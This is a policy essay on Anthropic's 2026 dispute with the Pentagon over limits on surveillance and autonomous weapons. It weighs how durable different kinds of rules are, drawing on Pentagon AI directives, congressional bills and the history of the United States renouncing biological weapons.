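Anthropic's supporters think an agency tried to capture the company and failed. After almost two years of defense work, Anthropic gave up a large customer and risked much more to keep two commitments. This is strong evidence against the idea that companies that take defense money always give in eventually. It is weaker evidence about the limits Anthropic dropped before the public was watching, because a company can quietly give up other limits and still defend its last two. The refusal was also a single decision by the chief executive on a subject he had written about for years. A company is more likely to drift through small decisions by engineers and sales staff, which the court record barely covers.

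People who doubt that engagement works can point to how little Anthropic's position helped when it objected. It had clearances, satisfied users and direct talks with senior officials, and Claude was then the only AI model on some classified systems. The Pentagon still chose to replace Claude. Most of what Anthropic achieved, including a court ruling on retaliation, proposals in Congress and perhaps better terms for OpenAI, came after it refused in public. But its refusal attracted so much attention partly because the military already relied on Claude. The same objections from a company that had never worked with the Pentagon could have gone unnoticed.

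The Pentagon and Thayer both think a supplier tried to control military decisions, though Thayer accepts Lin's point that an appeal to national security can't end judicial review. The best evidence for their view is the suggested phone call for exceptions and the executive's questions about the Venezuela operation. The evidence against it is that the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for years, Anthropic had never stopped an operation, and Amodei kept offering to help the military replace Claude.

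The charge of overreach gives the Pentagon a reasonable case for changing suppliers, which even Judge Lin said it could do, but not for telling an aircraft manufacturer to stop buying Anthropic's software for its own offices. On the evidence so far, Anthropic kept its two main commitments but failed to persuade the Pentagon to share them. Publicity was the most effective thing Anthropic tried, but Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the D.C. Circuit's decision could make contractors more careful about publicizing disagreements with the department.

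### The government's interest in Mythos

The government resumed talks with Anthropic within weeks of banning it. On April 7 the company announced Mythos, a new model, and a project to use it to defend computer systems. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access to the model. On April 17 Amodei had discussions at the White House about working together, which the company called "productive and constructive."

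Around the same time, according to news reports cited by the California court, the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had just told its staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. Lin noted that the government gave no evidence explaining why it would seek such help from a company it considered an intolerable risk. A defender of the designation might answer that finding software flaws is much less dangerous than planning a strike, because experts can check each flaw before acting on it.

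The interest in Mythos suggests that Anthropic still had something the government could not easily get elsewhere, despite what Hegseth had said about other suppliers. The company got back into meetings with senior officials in less than two months because it had a better model. But the Pentagon still did not accept the two limits, and in June, while agencies were discussing how to use Mythos, Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation.

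## Whether rules won from inside last

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement that kept Anthropic's two limits on surveillance and weapons. Six months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. The case for engagement assumes that limits won from inside will last longer than this. It matters more that they do because what the institution gains in return usually lasts, and soldiers who have learned to plan with a model will keep doing so after the safeguards are gone.

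### How hard a rule is to undo

An insider can win anything from a promise to a treaty. This table runs roughly from the easiest form to undo to the hardest.

| Form | Who can end it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Whoever made it | Google dropped its 2018 pledge on weapons in less than seven years |
| Internal policy | The official in charge, or a successor | The Pentagon's AI principles of 2020 |
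| Contract term | Either side, when the contract ends or comes up for renegotiation | Anthropic's two limits |
| Technical limit | The developer, or a customer who changes supplier | Refusals that a company trains into a model |
| Statute | Congress and the president together, or two-thirds of Congress | The duty to report waivers for autonomous weapons |
| Treaty | Any member government, for itself | The ban on biological weapons |

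The order is debatable, especially at the bottom. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 by giving six months' notice. He did it without a vote in Congress, which he would have needed to repeal a statute. In practice a treaty still tends to be harder to abandon, because other governments may then abandon it too.

A rule can also survive on paper while people stop obeying it. A statute and a treaty both banned torture when Justice Department lawyers defined the word so narrowly that the ban hardly restrained interrogators. A weak version of a rule can last for decades if nobody powerful wants to get rid of it.

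### The Pentagon's AI principles

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of technology executives and academics that advised the secretary of defense, started writing ethical principles for military AI in 2018. Google employees had protested against Project Maven that spring. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the board. The board consulted experts and the public for about 15 months and proposed its principles in October 2019.

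The Pentagon formally adopted five principles in February 2020, as Lopez reported in *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020). Under them, military AI should be:

- responsible, with people exercising judgement and answering for the results;
- equitable, with steps to minimize unintended bias;
- traceable, so that staff understand how a system works and can audit it;
- reliable, with testing for clearly defined uses;
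- governable, so that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The board wanted the Pentagon to "avoid" unintended bias, and the final version only promises to "minimize" it, but the advisers otherwise got most of what they proposed. Outsiders probably helped, because the Pentagon was trying to win back engineers who did not trust it, and a statement of ethics was an easy first step.

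The principles were easy to adopt partly because nobody outside the department could enforce them. A contractor or citizen who thought a system broke them had no court or regulator to complain to, so their strength depended on how much the next secretary cared about them.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons is older and more specific. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. A working group inside the Pentagon had drafted it. Human Rights Watch first called for a ban on "killer robots" only two days earlier, so that campaign can hardly have shaped the text.

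The directive covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that a person could exercise this judgment by studying an area and deciding to launch a weapon that then acts alone. Senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before operational use. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need".

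In January 2023 the Pentagon revised the directive. The new version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, states that the use of AI in these weapons "will be consistent with the DoD AI Ethical Principles". Breaking Defense reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for officials and a new working group, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the dangers and pointed out that it was valid only for a limited period.

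It is hard to tell how much the directive restrained anyone. Reporters asked repeatedly that year how the reviews were going, and DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes how little they learned. If the reviews stopped a dangerous weapon, the officials responsible could not easily cite that success later to defend the rule.

### What Hegseth's memorandum changed

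Hegseth did not repeal the principles, but the strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9 does not mention them. Under a heading that dismisses "Utopian Idealism" in responsible AI, he ordered the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. The memorandum also requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

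He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Read literally, its authority covers both the principles and the directive. He listed testing and certification as possible "blockers" and told the department that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

Defense One (2026) counts responsible AI among the things the strategy treats as obstacles, but Hegseth kept the phrase. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he explained what "responsible AI" would mean within the department from then on. Redefining a term attracts less attention than repealing a rule, and it leaves defenders with nothing definite to oppose.

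Hegseth argues that military AI is a race. A unit that waits a year for approval may have to fight with an outdated model, and some of the steps he wants to remove probably cause delay without making anyone safer. He was also entitled to change the policy. His predecessors had made these rules by signing documents, and nobody had promised that the next administration would agree with them.

The principles and the directive therefore remained formally in effect after January. But an official who cites them to delay a project now has to show that they are compatible with a later order from the secretary that prioritizes speed.

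On June 5 President Trump signed a memorandum that told Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) treats the memorandum as part of the administration's shift toward caution. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls civil liberties "non-negotiable" and describes a chain of command that runs from the American people through the president to the soldier. That chain of command is the Pentagon's best answer to people who want suppliers to set limits, because it identifies who is accountable to voters, but it leaves open what those accountable people may not do.

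CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. A yearly review can keep the rule current with the technology, but it also gives opponents of any limit a chance to remove it every year. OpenAI has a stake in the result because its contractual limit on autonomous weapons depends on Pentagon policy. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared in July, and the 2023 version stays in force until a new one replaces it.

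### The people who applied the rules

A rule inside an agency also depends on staff whose job is to apply it. The Pentagon's AI office still had a Responsible AI unit in February 2025, according to the Department of Defense's *CDAO Organizational Structure* (2025). That spring, officials told DefenseScoop that a noticeable number of key employees had left the office or were about to. Budget documents later showed that the office's technology directorate no longer existed, and DefenseScoop described an "exodus" of senior leaders and technical staff.

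In August 2025 the deputy secretary moved the whole office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering (CDAO, 2025). The people responsible for applying the principles now reported to an official who wanted fewer restrictions and would soon be arguing with Anthropic over its limits.

The departures began almost a year before Hegseth's memorandum, during cuts across the government, so hostility to AI ethics doesn't explain all of them. The reports describe the office as a whole, so they don't establish what happened to the Responsible AI unit. Still, the office lost many experienced people before its leaders received the order to revise the guidance.

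The Pentagon's 2027 budget request proposes cutting funding for its independent testing office by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The principle that AI should be reliable could stay unchanged on paper but have little effect if too few people are left to test the systems.

### What Congress had put out of reach

The new board had no power over some rules because Congress had made them. Most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has passed through the annual defense bill, as Kraus notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026). Congress passes that bill every year, so members can attach provisions that would probably fail as separate bills.

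Basumallik and colleagues trace how Congress used the annual defense bill to learn about Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The bill for 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The bill for 2025 adds annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons. The bill for 2026 requires written notice within 30 days whenever the Pentagon waives the directive, including the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex.

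These rules don't forbid any weapon, and the Pentagon can still waive every review, but it has to tell the lawmakers who control its budget. That is a check only if those lawmakers pay attention. The same bill required a committee of senior officials to be set up by April 1, 2026, to plan for advanced AI. At the end of June, no public document showed that the committee existed.

The 2026 bill also orders a Pentagon team to write, by June 2027, a framework for assessing AI models, including their "compliance with ethical principles". This gives the idea of ethical principles some basis in law. But Congress left the department wide discretion over the framework, so the officials who write it may decide how much the 2020 principles still count.

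### How the United States gave up biological weapons

The American renunciation of biological weapons has lasted more than half a century. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who spent the summer of 1963 as a consultant to the government's arms control agency, helped bring it about. He recalls visiting Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons center in Maryland, and asking why the country wanted such weapons. An officer told him they would be much cheaper than nuclear ones.

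Meselson thought this was a reason not to have them. The United States could afford nuclear weapons, and most of its possible enemies could not. If it developed a cheap way to kill whole cities, it would help poorer countries threaten it. Because this argument was about the state's security, officials could accept it without sharing his moral objections.

The argument did not end the program in 1963, and Meselson later worked from outside as well. In 1967 he and the biochemist John Edsall sent President Johnson a petition from about 5,000 scientists asking for a review of chemical and biological weapons. The next year thousands of sheep died in Utah near an Army site that had tested nerve gas. Nerve gas is a chemical weapon, but the scandal drew attention to both the chemical and biological programs, and members of Congress started asking questions.

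In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of the policy. Henry Kissinger, who had known Meselson at Harvard, was now President Nixon's national security adviser, and Meselson sent him papers during the review. On November 25 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited research to defense. In February 1970 he also renounced toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

Nobody can say how much of this was Meselson's doing. Nixon was under attack for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and wanted to show progress on arms control, and his defense secretary favored the change. But Meselson had a good argument ready when officials were undecided, and outside protest had helped reopen the question.

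The military gave up relatively little, because few commanders had built their plans around biological weapons. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, sunlight and weather can ruin an attack, and the wind may carry the disease back. The United States could already deter an enemy with nuclear weapons, and Nixon let the armed forces keep their chemical weapons, tear gas and herbicides. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still objected, and trials at sea in the 1960s had suggested that germs could infect people over a very large area, so the weapons had some military value.

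The decision then became harder to reverse. By 1973 the government had destroyed its stockpile and was turning part of Fort Detrick into a cancer research center, so a later president could not have restored the program by order alone. Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union wanted one that covered chemical weapons too, but dropped that demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. A law that President George H. W. Bush signed in 1990 made it a crime for anyone in the United States to develop or possess biological weapons. That law would still apply if a president withdrew from the treaty.

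### The Soviet violation

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, with tens of thousands of employees. Some of the Soviet officials involved reportedly believed the Americans were cheating too, since the unverified American renunciation gave them little reason to think otherwise.

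In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson considered this plausible for years, which suggests that someone who helped win an agreement may be slow to suspect the other side of breaking it. In 1992 he led a team there. The team mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that year that the military had caused the outbreak.

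American policy survived this discovery, probably because the armed forces still didn't want the weapons. Autonomous weapons are a much harder case because the Pentagon wants them. Evidence that China was secretly ignoring a treaty would create strong pressure to leave it. Inspectors would also have trouble finding a violation, since a software update could turn a drone that waits for a person's approval into one that doesn't.

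### The 2026 bills on military AI

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon set off the first serious attempt to turn limits on military AI into law. By March 11, Senator Adam Schiff and other Democrats were drafting bills on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the two subjects of the dispute, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act that month. It would prohibit three military uses of AI, including launching nuclear weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). The third is autonomous weapons that kill "without appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Responsible Statecraft.

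Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a stricter bill on June 2. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports that it would ban most fully autonomous weapons. It would also keep AI out of the targeting of nuclear weapons. No other senator had signed on to the bill when Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) appeared, and Gillibrand planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defense bill.

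A more moderate version got further. On June 8 Jack Reed and Chris Coons, two senior Democrats on defense, introduced a bill that the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted into its draft of the 2027 defense bill. According to Liang, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, that the system record how it selected targets, and that the Pentagon log failures and near misses. It would also write the directive's reviews into law, forbid AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

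The draft is weaker on surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. This fits the pattern from the environmental movement, where a state accepts the demands that serve its needs. Records of target selection, for example, help an army find faults.

Pentagon officials insist that they already comply with the limits in Slotkin's bill, according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. If that is true, they would give up as little under the law today as the Army did when the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. But armies had decades to learn that those weapons were of little use to them, while the Pentagon is still learning what AI can do and may want to keep options it has no plans to use.

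The House took a looser approach. Its version of the defense bill would give the Pentagon a year to update its own policy and would require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. The House passed the bill in July by 216 to 212, as Williams reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026).

Attaching limits to such a large bill exposes them to other disputes. Senator Elissa Slotkin claimed credit for the "first-ever guardrails" on the Pentagon's use of AI but voted against the bill in committee, mainly because of its size and the war in Iran, according to her office's *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026).

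*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that the Senate's version of the defense authorization bill was still the committee's draft on October 15. A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits. Congress often settles the final text in December, and at the start of that month the limits still appeared to be proposals.

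The Senate draft also calls for a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, but the Pentagon did not have to wait for the draft to pursue its own plans. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth proposed the command in early October and that an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for it by December 2.

If the limits pass, both insiders and outsiders will have contributed. Legislators acted because a supplier had refused in public and because, in Liang's view, they were uneasy about the administration's changes to AI policy. But much of what they would enact comes from the directive, including the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the system of reviews, which Pentagon officials worked out in 2012 with no law in mind. An insider's policy can therefore be useful even after the institution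 loses interest in it, because legislators in a hurry prefer wording that the military has already worked under.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 AI companies and the White House agreed on an accord, a set of voluntary commitments. Such commitments are the easiest kind of rule to undo, but the White House's involvement makes it riskier for a company to back out. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic has shown how much the government can hurt a company that displeases it. Relying on the White House also makes the accord fragile, because companies may lose interest in it as soon as a president does. The accord is mainly the work of insiders, though nobody has shown how far public worry about AI pushed them into it.
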